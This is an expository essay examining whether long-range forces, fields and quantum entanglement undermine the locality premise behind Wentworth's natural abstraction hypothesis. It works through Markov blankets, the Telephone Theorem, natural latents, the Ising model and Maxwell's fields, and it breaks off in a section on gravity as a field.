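# Long-range forces, fields and quantum entanglement as challenges to the locality premise of natural abstraction

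## How the argument for natural abstractions uses locality

According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, the information about a system that matters far away from it is low-dimensional, meaning a few numbers are enough to describe it, and many kinds of mind converge on the same summaries of that information. John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend), has developed the idea since about 2020.

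A box of gas may contain 10²³ molecules, but an engineer can predict how hard the gas will push on a piston from little more than its temperature and density. In *Natural Abstractions*, a review and critique of Wentworth's programme, Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) describe a mouse fleeing from a cat. The mouse has to track the cat's position and direction, but it can ignore the motion of each hair because noise makes such small effects unpredictable by the time they reach the mouse.

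In episode 15 of the AXRP podcast, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), Wentworth split the hypothesis into three claims: many different agents arrive at roughly the same abstractions, humans mostly use those abstractions already, and the abstractions come from information that stays relevant at a distance. If he is right, researchers can hope to find human concepts inside AI systems. His mathematics so far concerns the third claim and relies on the locality of physics.

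That fact, the locality premise, is that physical variables interact directly only with near neighbours, so all influence between distant regions passes through intermediate layers. Gravity, radio waves and entangled particles seem at first to violate it. Whether they do, and how much it would matter, depends on exactly what the argument requires.

### Information, graphs and blankets

A random variable is a quantity whose value is uncertain, together with a probability for each value it might take. The result of a coin toss is one. Its entropy, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), measures the uncertainty in bits, and a fair coin has an entropy of one bit. The mutual information between two variables is the number of bits that a person learns about one by observing the other:

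I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y)

Here H(X,Y) is the entropy of the pair. Suppose X is a fair coin toss and a witness reports it as Y, but gets it wrong one time in ten. Then I(X;Y) is about 0.53 bits. If a second person passes on the report as Z, with the same error rate, I(X;Z) is only about 0.32 bits.

Conditional mutual information is the information that two variables still share for someone who already knows a third:

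I(X;Z|Y) = H(X,Y) + H(Y,Z) − H(Y) − H(X,Y,Z)

In the chain of reports this quantity is zero. Anyone who has heard the first report Y learns nothing more about the toss from Z, which is only Y with extra mistakes. Statisticians say that Y screens off X from Z, which means P(X,Z|Y) = P(X|Y) P(Z|Y). Knowing a third variable can also increase the information two others share. If two fair coins are tossed and a third variable records whether they match, the coins share no information at first, but given the third variable each coin determines the other, so they share a full bit. Whether one variable screens off two others from each other depends on how all three are connected.

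An interaction graph has one node per variable and an edge between any two variables that interact directly. Suppose five small magnets in a row are in thermal equilibrium, and each interacts only with the magnets beside it. Their graph is a line, which is sparse because no node has more than two edges. The middle magnet forms a Markov blanket between the left pair and the right pair, meaning that the two pairs are independent given its state, so I(left;right|middle) = 0. If every magnet instead interacts directly with every other, each pair of nodes has its own edge, and no set of the remaining magnets separates any two of them.

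Wentworth's graphs are directed causal models in which each node stands for a variable at one place and time, so a blanket can run through time as well as space. He gives the example of a box that is closed and later opened. In between, the contents can affect the outside only through the walls, or through their state at the moments of closing and opening.

### The Telephone Theorem

Wentworth's best-known result, the Telephone Theorem, is named after the party game in which players whisper a message down a line. He considers a sequence of Markov blankets M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on, each enclosing the one before, and asks what information about the first is still present in the distant ones. The proof takes four steps.

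1. The blankets form a Markov chain, a sequence in which each member depends on the past only through its immediate predecessor. Anything inside Mₙ can reach Mₙ₊₁ only through Mₙ, so I(M₁;Mₙ₊₁|Mₙ) = 0.

2. Information about the origin cannot rise along the chain. The information that Mₙ and Mₙ₊₁ together carry about M₁ splits up in two ways: I(M₁;Mₙ) + I(M₁;Mₙ₊₁|Mₙ) = I(M₁;Mₙ₊₁) + I(M₁;Mₙ|Mₙ₊₁). The second term on the left is zero, by the first step. Hence I(M₁;Mₙ₊₁) equals I(M₁;Mₙ) minus a loss, I(M₁;Mₙ|Mₙ₊₁), that is never negative.

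3. A quantity that never rises and never falls below zero must approach a limit, provided that it starts out finite. The losses therefore shrink towards zero.

4. Let fₙ(Mₙ) be the distribution P(M₁|Mₙ), which contains everything that Mₙ reveals about the origin. When the losses vanish, Mₙ and Mₙ₊₁ each screen off the other from M₁. Then P(M₁|Mₙ) = P(M₁|Mₙ₊₁), which is to say that fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁).

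Wentworth calls the last equation a deterministic constraint, meaning that some feature of one layer equals some feature of the next. Along an endless chain, only information that such constraints carry will survive. If each person in the chain of coin reports errs one time in ten, the tenth report holds less than 0.01 bits of information about the toss. But if every player in the whispering game garbles the words and keeps the length of the message, the last player still receives a message of the original length.

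His physical examples follow the same pattern. A thermometer some way from a toaster measures the toaster's temperature through many layers of air, and each layer corresponds to a whisperer. In a closed box of gas, the layers are snapshots of all the molecules at successive moments. Collisions amplify tiny uncertainties until the details of the early state no longer help predict the late one. The energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box stay the same from snapshot to snapshot, and physicists use these variables to describe a gas.

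The constraints need not hold exactly at any finite stage. Wentworth imagines someone who cuts two pieces of string to match a first piece, discards the original, then cuts two more to match each copy, and so on. Each cut has an independent error of standard deviation σ, so no piece exactly matches the one it was copied from. But the average length in a generation changes less and less as the copies multiply, and it always gives the original length to within about σ. Chan, Lang and Jenner, who wrote out the theorem formally, therefore state it in terms of convergence. In their appendix, *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions*, they warn that the equation fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁) may have probability zero for every n.

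The summary also depends on the sequence of blankets chosen. Daniel Filan, the AXRP host, asked about a house with a directional antenna that beams out *The Simpsons*. Wentworth agreed that blankets drawn along the beam preserve the episode while blankets drawn in another direction lose it, so each sequence may yield its own abstraction.

### From infinite chains to finite distances

The theorem describes an infinite limit, but people use abstractions at finite range. Chan and colleagues point to the speed of a turning gear, which matters to someone a few feet away but is a lost detail in another galaxy. Wentworth accepted the criticism. One response is his Lightcone Theorem, which holds exactly at finite distances.

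The argument uses a Gibbs sampler, a procedure that generates random states of a system by changing a few variables at a time. The sampler starts from a state X₀ drawn from the system's probability distribution. At each step it picks some variables that are not neighbours of one another and redraws each at random, given the current values of its neighbours. After T steps the state is X_T. The theorem is that any regions of X_T at least 2T edges apart are independent given X₀.

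The proof relies on a limit to how fast influence can spread through the graph. A fresh random draw at one node can influence only the neighbouring nodes at the next step, so by step T its influence has spread fewer than T edges. No fresh draw can therefore affect two regions that are 2T apart, and only X₀ can have affected both. The "light" here moves at one edge per step of an algorithm and is unrelated to physical light. If every node has an edge to every other, all distances equal one, so no two regions are far enough apart for the theorem to apply.

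The exact result relies on X₀, which is a full copy of the system. Wentworth wants to keep only the part of X₀ that is relevant to X_T, which is the function that assigns ln P(X_T = x|X₀) to each possible final state x. He hopes that a much smaller approximation to this function will be enough. When he published the theorem, he had neither a good approximation nor an efficient way to represent one.

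In *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, Wentworth took another approach, which doesn't use a chain of blankets. He proposed that a good abstraction is information that many parts of a system each contain. For example, you can tell how fast a whole gear turns from any small patch of it. He argued that this definition yields the same summaries as the Telephone Theorem, but he only sketched the proofs, and he later told Chan, Lang and Jenner that one of them was wrong.

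Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, put the idea on firmer ground. A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain observations without being one of them. Λ is a natural latent over the observables X₁, …, Xₙ if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: the observables are independent given Λ, so P(x₁, …, xₙ|Λ) is the product of the separate P(xⱼ|Λ).
- Redundancy: each observable alone determines Λ, so Λ = fⱼ(Xⱼ) for every j. In the approximate version the leftover uncertainty H(Λ|Xⱼ) is at most some small ε.

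The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Any one of several well-separated chunks of the gas is enough to estimate the temperature very precisely, which gives redundancy. Given the temperature, the molecular details of one chunk provide almost no information about those of another, which gives mediation.

Suppose that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observables, X₁ and X₂, and that each has a latent that mediates between the observables. If Alice's latent meets both conditions for being natural, it is a function of Bob's, whichever mediator he uses. Both observables contain Alice's latent, and anything they share must pass through Bob's mediator, so his mediator contains it too. Conversely, Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his mediator, so Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of his only if each observable determines it.

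The result is robust to small errors. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin of unknown bias flipped 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. Knowing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the first, so the theorem guarantees that the bias determines that median to within about 0.12 bits.

### Where the argument needs locality

The argument uses locality most visibly in the first step of the Telephone Theorem. The proof holds for any Markov chain, but applying it to the world requires a reason to think the world contains long chains of Markov blankets. Wentworth argues that many layers must lie between distant things "because the physics of our universe is local". In the AXRP interview, he appealed to the light-speed limit, saying that things interact directly only with what is nearby in spacetime and affect everything else through intermediaries.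 His blankets there are nested four-dimensional spheres in spacetime, though he added that other surfaces would also work.

In a forum discussion of the theorem, Wentworth wrote that the equations of physics are "generally local in both time and space", and that this makes causal graphs a natural way to model the world. A commenter replied that the most fundamental equations are not local, and that the useful ones are local only because people can do little in practice with the other kind. The commenter named no equation, and physicists use "local" in several senses, so the two may have meant different things. The worry is still serious, because if physicists mostly write down the equations they can handle, the locality of those equations is weaker evidence about the world than it looks.

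The argument also uses locality to choose variables. All the definitions assume some division of the world into variables, and Chan and colleagues show that the choice of division can change what counts as an abstraction. Suppose that two particles on a line are known to be either both to the left of zero or both to the right. Either particle's position is then enough to tell which side the other is on, so the side is redundant information. Physicists also describe such a pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, and in that description the redundancy can disappear.

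Wentworth replied that the local structure of the universe gives "a very strong preferred way" to slice it up. He argued that nobody should use variables that mix the states of five distant patches of spacetime, and that the choice of variables within each patch doesn't affect the result. One of the critics objected that the centre of mass of many particles mixes all of them and is still a reasonable variable. The critic also argued that a long series of local changes of variables, on overlapping patches, adds up to a change that involves everything. If the critic is right, locality constrains the choice of variables less than Wentworth needs, even in a world where every force acts only on contact.

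Wentworth and Lorell's theorem assumes no graph, and its proof does not require X₁ and X₂ to be far apart in space or time, though they usually picture them that way. Locality instead gives a reason to expect natural latents to exist, since not every distribution has them. An exact natural latent exists only if the observables are independent given the value of a deterministic constraint between them. In the case of the gas, chaos and some distance between the chunks together make this approximately true. If locality failed, the theorem would still hold, but it could apply to fewer cases.

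### A blanket can be very large

None of this yet makes the summaries small. Consider a cubic grid in which each variable interacts with its six nearest neighbours. A cube with L variables along each edge contains L³ variables, and its blanket is the layer of 6L² variables just outside its faces. The blanket has 600 variables for a cube of 1,000 (L = 10), and six million for a cube of a billion (L = 1,000). For a lump of solid with 10²³ atoms, the blanket has roughly 10¹⁶ atoms, which is ten million times fewer but still far too many for a mind to use as a concept.

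Physicists have a precise version of this count. Wolf and colleagues (2007), in *Area laws in quantum systems*, consider classical systems in thermal equilibrium whose interactions have a finite range. They show that the mutual information between a region A and everything outside it, B, grows with the area of the boundary and not with the volume. The reason, as *Many body physics from a quantum information perspective* (2010) sets it out, is the blanket property itself: all correlation between A and B equals the correlation between the two layers where they meet. If each variable has d possible values, then

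I(A;B) = I(∂A;∂B) ≤ H(∂A) ≤ |∂A| log₂ d

where ∂A is the layer of A that touches B and |∂A| is the number of variables in it. Quantum systems lack the exact blanket property in general, but a similar ceiling holds for them. *Entropic measures of quantum information* (2026) gives a bound for any fixed temperature above absolute zero that grows at most with the boundary, if the interactions are bounded and of finite range.

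Locality limits how much information a region can share with its surroundings, and for large regions this limit is far lower than it would be without locality. But the limit rises with the size of the region. It also rises along Wentworth's chain of nested spheres, because in ordinary space a shell ten times farther out has a hundred times as many variables and so can carry more information. If little information reaches the distant shells, something other than locality has removed it.

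Chan and colleagues attribute this loss of information to noise and chaos. If the molecules in the box of gas obeyed exact, reversible laws and nothing disturbed the box, each snapshot would completely determine the next. The mutual information with the first snapshot would never fall, and the "summary" that survives in the limit would be the position and velocity of every molecule. Wentworth avoids this result by starting from quantum uncertainty, which the collisions amplify. Where noise is weak, a lot of information can travel a long way, as when starlight crosses light-years of nearly empty space. The Telephone Theorem applies whether noise is strong or weak.

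Wentworth did not always distinguish the two claims. He once wrote that it was "now basically proven" that far-away information has a summary of much lower dimension than the system, though he noted that the dimension itself still needed work. Elsewhere he cited the Telephone Theorem as the reason distant parts interact through a relatively low-dimensional summary. Chan, Lang and Jenner object that the theorem does not constrain the size of P(M₁|Mₙ), and that it also applies to chains in which all information survives. They agree that the universe has good small summaries, but they think the evidence for this comes from examples and intuition, and that the theorems do not significantly support it.

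Wentworth largely conceded in his reply. He wrote that intuitions from physics had led him for a time to treat deterministic constraints as low-dimensional in practice, and that he now thought this was "arguably not true in general at all". He also agreed that the results leave out how a mind encodes its abstractions. The critics illustrate this omission with a scrambling function that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The scrambled message contains all the information in the original, as measured by mutual information, but a reader cannot feasibly recover the original from it.

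The remaining claim is that, in practice, people can choose chunks of the world whose far-away summaries are low-dimensional. This is an empirical claim, and Wentworth presents it as one in his slides for the Topos Institute, a mathematics research centre. His own experiments have given mixed results. In random networks of variables with linear relations and Gaussian noise, he compared two distant regions of 110 nodes each and found that between three and ten dimensions captured what they shared. He had hoped to extend the method to chaotic systems by linear approximation, but gave that up when he saw that behaviour near a single state does not show which information chaos will erase. By his account, an attempt to calculate abstractions inside an image-generating neural network worked well, but two attempts in the Game of Life "basically did not work". The Game of Life is a grid of cells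 in which each cell's next state depends only on itself and its eight neighbours, so the locality premise holds there perfectly. The method of calculation may be at fault, but perfect locality did not make the summaries easy to find.

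## Five meanings of locality that can come apart

The Game of Life is local in two ways. Each cell responds only to its eight neighbours, and so no change can spread faster than one cell per step. Physicists also use the word "local" for three other properties, and a system can have some of the five without the rest. For variables spread out in space, the definitions are:

1. Short-range interactions: each variable interacts directly with at most m others, all within a distance R, and neither m nor R grows with the size of the system. The interaction graph is then sparse and all its edges are short.
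2. Top speed: for some fixed speed v, a change at one place makes no difference to the probabilities of anything at distance d until a time d/v has passed. Approximate versions allow a tiny effect before then.
3. Decaying correlations: the correlation between two variables at distance r is at most C e^(−r/ξ), where C and ξ are constants. ξ is the correlation length.
4. Blanket condition: given the state of a layer B of fixed thickness around any region A, that region is independent of everything beyond the layer, C. In symbols, I(A;C|B) = 0. In approximate versions this quantity falls towards zero as the layer gets thicker.
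5. Local causality: two experimenters, too far apart for any signal to pass between them in time, choose settings x and y and record outcomes a and b. If λ is a complete account of their shared past, then P(a,b|x,y,λ) = P(a|x,λ) P(b|y,λ). The physicist John Bell proposed this condition.

### What the argument needs

The Telephone Theorem requires only one of the five meanings of locality, the blanket condition. Wentworth believes this condition holds because interactions are short-range and have a maximum speed.

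A limit on how fast influences travel is, by itself, weak evidence that whatever lies between two things screens them off from each other. Suppose someone packs the two gloves of a pair into identical boxes without looking, and posts one to Lima and the other to Oslo. Nothing travels faster than light, but whoever opens the box in Lima learns immediately which glove is in Oslo. The gloves would still be correlated given a full description of everything that now lies between the two cities. Only the packing, which is in the past, screens off one glove from the other, so a Markov blanket for the gloves has to extend through time, as Wentworth's spheres in spacetime do. Local causality is the claim that the shared past is always enough to screen off events that are too far apart to influence each other.

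Decaying correlations play a different part. Abstractions depend on the few correlations that persist, so if all correlations died out, there would be nothing to summarise. In *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, Wentworth gives the example of typing "4+3" into a Python shell. The exact voltages in the processor are irrelevant more than a few microns away, except for the high-level information they carry. That information reaches the screen intact because engineers design computers to preserve it.

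A system can also fail the blanket condition and still have a small summary. In the Curie–Weiss model, for instance, every magnet interacts equally with every other, and the average magnetisation can replace a blanket by summarising how the other magnets affect any one of them.

### From interactions to blankets

The Hammersley–Clifford theorem establishes that short-range interactions guarantee blankets for a large class of systems. Clifford writes in *Markov Random Fields in Statistics* that he and John Hammersley worked it out in Berkeley in 1971, extending a result about two-state variables on a square grid, and never published the paper.

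A clique is a set of nodes that are all neighbours of one another. A single node counts as one, and so does a pair joined by an edge. Suppose that a distribution P is strictly positive, meaning that every combination of values has a probability above zero. The theorem states that P satisfies the blanket condition on a graph if and only if it is a product of factors, one for each clique K:

P(x) = (1/Z) ∏ f_K(x_K)

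Here x_K stands for the values of the variables in K, and the constant Z makes the probabilities add up to one.

The probability distribution of a physical system at thermal equilibrium is often a product of local factors. A state with energy E has probability proportional to e^(−E/kT), where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. If the energy is a sum of terms that each involve a few neighbouring particles, the exponential turns the sum into a product of factors, one for each term. Every state has a positive probability as long as the temperature is above absolute zero and no state has infinite energy.

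Blankets follow from the factors in a few steps. Let B separate A from C in the graph. No edge joins A to C, so no clique contains members of both, and each factor depends either on A and B or on B and C. The distribution therefore has the form g(a,b) h(b,c). Once b is fixed, this is a function of a times a function of c, so A and C are independent given B. This half of the theorem holds even if some factors are zero, as *Variations on Undirected Graphical Models and their Relationships* (Heckerman, Meek and Richardson, 2004) notes in summarising earlier work by the statistician Steffen Lauritzen.

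The step from blankets back to factors does need positivity. The textbook chapter *Gibbs states* gives a formula for each factor as an alternating sum of logarithms of probabilities. For two binary variables, with all the others held at zero, the sum is

ln P(1,1) − ln P(1,0) − ln P(0,1) + ln P(0,0)

If the two variables are independent given the rest, this is zero and they don't need to share a factor. But if one of the probabilities is zero, its logarithm is infinite and the formula doesn't work.

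A standard counterexample, due to John Moussouris, has four bits in a ring and eight equally likely states: 0000, 1000, 1100, 1110, 1111, 0111, 0011 and 0001. Opposite bits are independent given the other two, so the blanket condition holds. However, the distribution can't be written as a product of four factors, one for each edge. The state 0110 never occurs, so at least one of its four factors would have to be zero. But the factors for its first two edges also occur in 0111, the third occurs in 1110 and the fourth in 0000, and all of those states are possible, so none of the factors can be zero.

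Gandolfi and Lenarda (2016), in *A note on Gibbs and Markov random fields with constraints*, think this example proves less than people suppose, because it amounts to four independent fair coins plus a rule that forbids eight of the sixteen outcomes, and such a rule need not come from the forces between the parts. They also give an example that avoids this objection, in which one state has probability 2/9 and seven others have probability 1/9 each.

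Testing for blankets one variable at a time can also mislead when some probabilities are zero. Heckerman and colleagues describe an example of Lauritzen's with five bits in a row, U, W, X, Y and Z. U and Z are fair coins, W copies U, Y copies Z, and X is the product of W and Y. Each bit is independent of the rest given its immediate neighbours. Yet X does not screen off W from Y, because if X is 0 and W is 1, Y must be 0. Given X, W and Y share about 0.19 bits of information. The one-variable test misses this dependence because it conditions W on U, which already determines W. If every combination of values has positive probability, passing the test for every variable guarantees the blanket condition for every region.

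Gandolfi and Lenarda's distinction between forces and rules matters for conserved quantities. If a sealed box holds exactly 1,000 molecules, then given the state of a layer across the middle, counting the molecules on the left still determines the number on the right. The blanket condition therefore fails at any single moment, even if the molecules exert only short-range forces on each other. The failure involves only one number, the number of molecules, which is one of the quantities Wentworth wants his theorem to pick out.

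The theorem covers classical probability distributions. In quantum systems, the terms of the energy may not commute, so the order in which they act matters, and screening off is then in general only approximate. Yang (2026), in *Improved estimate of local Markovianity for quantum Gibbs states*, proves that for finite-range interactions at any temperature above zero, the conditional mutual information between two regions shrinks exponentially as the layer between them widens. The proof requires the two regions and the layer to make up the whole system. Classical blankets can likewise fail when a model leaves variables out, as all models used in practice do.

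### A row of magnets

The Ising model, a standard model of magnetism, is simple enough that we can check most of these conditions by hand. In its one-dimensional form, each magnet in a long row points up (s = +1) or down (s = −1), and the energy is E = −J Σ sᵢsᵢ₊₁. When J is positive, neighbours that point the same way have lower energy.

To find the correlation between distant magnets, let bᵢ = sᵢsᵢ₊₁, which is +1 if two neighbours agree and −1 if they disagree. The energy is then −J Σ bᵢ, so the probability of a state is a product of separate factors, one for each bᵢ. The bᵢ are therefore independent, and each has the average

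(e^(J/kT) − e^(−J/kT)) / (e^(J/kT) + e^(−J/kT)) = tanh(J/kT)

Multiplying the r values of b between two magnets gives the product of the two magnets, because every magnet in between appears twice and s² = 1. Hence the correlation at distance r is

⟨s₀s_r⟩ = tanh(J/kT)^r

With J/kT = 1, neighbouring magnets point the same way 88% of the time, so the row behaves like the earlier chain of coin reports with an error rate of 12%. Neighbours have a correlation of 0.76 and share 0.47 bits. At r = 10 the correlation is about 0.066, and the shared information is roughly 0.003 bits. At r = 50 the correlation is about one millionth. The correlation length is 3.7 spacings.

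Interactions are short-range by construction, and any single magnet is a blanket between the magnets on either side of it. The model doesn't specify how the magnets change over time, so a top speed can be defined only after adding a rule for updating them. With the Gibbs sampler, a change spreads by at most one magnet per step. Local causality holds trivially, because the model involves no choice of measurement and the state of the magnets describes it completely.

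Cooling the row of spins lengthens the correlations without removing the Markov blankets. At J/kT = 3, the correlation length is about 200 spacings. The two-dimensional Ising model has a critical point, where correlations fall off only as a power of distance. Yang points out that classical systems in thermal equilibrium keep their blankets even at a phase transition.

At J/kT = 1, the state of one magnet has almost no bearing on the state of another fifty places away. But an observer who does not know the temperature can use any stretch of 10,000 neighbouring pairs to estimate how often neighbours agree, with an error of about 0.3 percentage points, and calculate J/kT from that. Distant stretches are almost independent given J/kT, so J/kT is an approximate natural latent in Wentworth and Lorell's sense. A single magnet is no longer a blanket for this observer, because each side of the row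 provides evidence about the temperature and hence about the other side.

### Information that no single variable holds

Looking for uncorrelated variables can fail as a way to find blankets, as the earlier example of two coins and a record of whether they match shows. Call the coins X and Y and the record Z, their exclusive-or, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. If X is at one end of a room, Y at the other and Z in the middle, no two of the variables are correlated, but Z does not screen off X from Y.

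Zero probabilities are not the cause here. If Z is wrong one time in ten, every combination of values is possible and all pairs remain independent, but X and Y still share 0.53 bits of information given Z. By the Hammersley–Clifford theorem, an energy cannot produce this distribution if its terms only join X with Z and Z with Y. The energy needs a term that joins all three variables directly.

Wentworth calls information of this sort "distributed information". To measure it, he compares the best prediction of Y from several clues X₁, …, Xₙ with a cruder prediction that treats the clues as independent given Y:

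P̃(Y|X) ∝ P(Y) ∏ P(Xᵢ|Y)

The distributed information is the average gap between the two predictions in bits (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). For predicting Z from X and Y in the noiseless example, it is one bit, which is all the information there is about Z. In a network of earthquake sensors, by contrast, each sensor detects the earthquake by itself, and losing one does little harm.

He conjectured that in a large system, where many noisy and unobserved variables lie between the observed ones, noise tends to wipe out distributed information. In an early draft he called this information "entanglement information" so that the conjecture would sound familiar to physicists, who know that noise tends to destroy quantum entanglement among many particles.

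Arithmetic makes this plausible. Reading one fair bit with a 10% chance of error gives 0.53 bits of information, like the witness's report of the coin toss. If the message is instead the parity of ten fair bits (whether the number of 1s is odd or even), and each reading has the same chance of error, the observer gets only about 0.008 bits. Each extra bit multiplies the correlation between the observed parity and the true parity by 0.8.

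Wentworth proved part of the conjecture, namely that on average, an observer who does not know the hidden variables has no more distributed information than one who does. *Integrating hidden variables improves approximation*, another of his posts, extends the argument to any approximate model but does not estimate how much the approximation improves. So the proof does not show whether distributed information falls close to zero.

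He also ran a quick numerical test on 1,000 normally distributed variables with random linear links. Among 100 of them, a single shared pattern accounted for about 98.9% of the correlations, by one measure of size. With weaker links, nearly all the variables were independent. This fits his picture, in which information is either confined to one variable or present in many. But the test could not have produced the exclusive-or example, because jointly normal variables that are pairwise independent are also mutually independent. In some physical systems, including quantum materials with topological order, information spread over many parts also resists local noise.

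Two further cases show that a model can have local interactions without a maximum speed of influence, or the reverse. In the heat equation, each point exchanges heat only with its immediate surroundings, but warming one point raises the temperature everywhere at once, though only minutely far away. Electric charges influence each other no faster than light, but a model that leaves out the field between them has to link distant charges directly.

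| Holds | Fails | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Short-range interactions | Top speed | Heat equation |
| Top speed | Short-range interactions | Electric charges in a model without the field |
| Short-range interactions, blanket condition | Decaying correlations | Ising model at its critical point |
| Decaying correlations | Short-range interactions, blanket condition | Exclusive-or of two distant bits |
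| Blanket condition | Short-range interactions | Moussouris's ring of four bits |
| Short-range interactions | Blanket condition | Sealed box with a known number of molecules |
| Short-range interactions, decaying correlations | Blanket condition | Quantum materials with topological order |
| Top speed, local causality | Decaying correlations, blanket condition at a single moment | Pair of gloves in separate boxes |
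| Short-range interactions, top speed | Local causality | Bell violations with entangled particles |

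## Fields as the carriers of gravity and electromagnetism

Newton's law of gravitation gives every pair of particles an energy of −Gm₁m₂/r, where r is the distance between them. Coulomb's law gives every pair of charges an energy of e₁e₂/4πε₀r. Neither law has a cut-off distance or a delay. The total energy of N particles has N(N−1)/2 such terms, one for each pair, so the interaction graph is complete. For a gram of hydrogen, this graph has about 2 × 10⁴⁷ edges.

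In Newton's theory, the Moon pulls on the water directly, so no set of intermediate particles can be a Markov blanket. Even if someone recorded the position of every atom between the Moon and the Atlantic, the Moon's position would still help to predict the tide. The Telephone Theorem applies to chains of Markov blankets, so it cannot be used here.

Ordinary matter also cannot block gravity. *Anti-gravity à la Carlotto-Schoen* (Chruściel, 2016) gives a short proof. If a finite body exerted no gravitational force in some region stretching out to infinity, Newton's potential would have to be constant all around the body at large distances, because it is so smooth in empty space. The total flux of the gravitational field through a large sphere around the body would then be zero. Since that flux is proportional to the mass inside and mass is never negative, the sphere would contain no matter.

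Newton disliked the action at a distance in his theory of gravity. According to Galchen and Albert, in *Nonlocality from Newton to Maxwell*, he tried several local accounts, including one that filled empty space with tiny jiggling particles, and came to see action at a distance as a sign that his theory had missed the fundamentals. Electricity and magnetism posed the same problem until the nineteenth century, when Michael Faraday and James Clerk Maxwell began to treat fields as real.

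### Adding the field

The standard reply to the objection is that a list of particles leaves out some of the variables. For electromagnetism it goes as follows.

1. Give each point of space an electric field E and a magnetic field B, which is six numbers per point.

2. Maxwell's equations fix how these numbers change: ∂E/∂t = c² curl B − J/ε₀ and ∂B/∂t = −curl E. The curl measures how a field circulates around a point and depends only on the field in the immediate surroundings. J is the electric current at the point itself.

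3. A charge e moving at velocity v feels the force e(E + v × B), which depends only on the fields where the charge is. No equation now joins two distant charges.

4. Draw a closed surface around a region. What happens inside can affect the outside only by changing the fields on the surface or by sending particles through it. A blanket for a stretch of time therefore consists of the fields on the surface throughout, any particles that cross, and the state inside at the start, much like Wentworth's box that someone closes and later opens.

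The blanket must include both the field's value and its rate of change, because the value at one instant does not determine what the field does next. A photograph of a ripple on a pond, for example, does not show which way the ripple is moving. In Maxwell's theory, the electric field E and the magnetic field B together provide both, since E contains the rate of change of the potential from which physicists calculate B.

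Maggs and Rossetto, in *Local Simulation Algorithms for Coulomb Interactions*, turned a complete graph into a sparse one. They wanted faster simulations, because computing Coulomb forces takes up most of the running time for a large biological molecule. They place charges on the sites of a cubic grid and an electric flux on each link between neighbouring sites. The energy is (ε₀/2) Σ E², summed over the links, and the fluxes leaving each site must add up to its charge divided by ε₀. At thermal equilibrium, the probability of a configuration is a product of factors, each involving at most one site and its six links. Such local factors guarantee Markov blankets even when some factors are zero, so the fluxes through any closed surface screen off the charges inside from those outside.

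Summing over all possible fluxes recovers the long-range forces. Any field that obeys the constraint splits into a part −grad φ, which the charges determine, and a part that only circulates, and the energies of the two parts add. The sum over circulating fields gives the same constant wherever the charges are, which leaves e^(−U/kT), where U is the Coulomb energy, with a term for every pair of charges. The charges therefore have the same probability distribution whether or not the graph includes the field, but leaving the field out turns a sparse graph into one that links every pair of charges.

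Maggs and Rossetto checked their local method by simulating 36 charges on a 6 × 6 × 6 grid, both with that method and by calculating the full Coulomb energy at every step. The correlations between charges agreed well. The field in their simulation spreads by diffusion rather than as light does, so these equilibrium blankets do not depend on the field's true dynamics.

### Taking the field away again

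Maxwell's equations can also be solved for the field in terms of the charges. If no radiation comes in from outside, the electric potential at place x and time t is

φ(x,t) = (1/4πε₀) ∫ ρ(x′, t − |x − x′|/c) / |x − x′| d³x′

where ρ is the density of charge. Physicists call this a retarded potential, because each charge contributes according to where it was when light now arriving at x would have left it. Substituting it into the force law removes the field and leaves every charge depending directly on the past of every other.

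Richard Feynman began from this picture as a student. His Nobel lecture, *The Development of the Space-Time View of Quantum Electrodynamics* (Feynman, 1965), describes an atom that shakes in the Sun and an electron in his eye that shakes eight minutes later, with nothing in between. In the theory he then built with John Wheeler, charges affect one another half through such delayed forces and half through advanced forces, which run backwards in time. The advanced effects cancel if surrounding matter absorbs all the light. The theory's interaction graph has edges 150 million kilometres long, and because they run both ways in time, it is not a directed causal graph of the kind Wentworth uses.

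Without a field, the present positions and velocities of the charges are not enough to predict what they will do next. Predicting a system one light-minute across would require at least the last minute of each charge's history. Feynman called field values "bookkeeping variables" for that history. Lazarovici (2018), in *Against Fields*, goes further and argues that electromagnetic fields do not exist. On his account, physicists replace particles' histories with infinitely many field values so that they can describe the world one instant at a time.

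The best evidence for his view concerns point charges. Deckert and Hartenstein (2016), in *On the initial value formulation of classical electrodynamics*, calculated what happens if a moving charge starts out with the field of a charge at rest. The old field persists wherever light from the starting point has not yet arrived, a new field forms behind it, and an infinitely sharp front travels between the two. To avoid such fronts, the initial field has to match the charge's past, so the equations again refer to earlier times. Hartenstein and Hubert (2018), in *When Fields Are Not Degrees of Freedom*, conclude that fields are not independent variables. But if each charge is spread over a small volume, the fronts become smooth, and mathematicians have proved that the charges and fields at one moment, if reasonably regular, determine what follows.

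Blankets exist whether or not fields are real. Even if a field is only a record of what charges did earlier, the part of that record relevant to a region is available at the region's surface.

The dispute is more awkward for Wentworth's other use of locality. He told his critics that the local structure of the universe picks out the right variables, but electromagnetism has that structure only if the model already includes the right variables. This circularity is not vicious, because few additions to the model would work so well. Six numbers per point are enough for any number of charges, and as Galchen and Albert recount, adding the fields also restored the conservation of energy and led to a prediction of the speed of light. Lazarovici replies that the Wheeler–Feynman theory also conserves energy, although the conserved quantity depends on stretches of trajectory rather than a single instant.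 Either way, a mind that models bodies without fields will have long-range edges in its model.

### Gravity as a field

Newton's theory can also be written with a field, the gravitational potential φ, which obeys Δφ = 4πGρ, where ρ is now the density of mass and Δφ compares the potential at a point with its average nearby. With φ as a variable, the interactions are short-range, but as with the heat equation, effects have no maximum speed. The equation contains no rate of change over time, so moving a mass changes φ everywhere at once.

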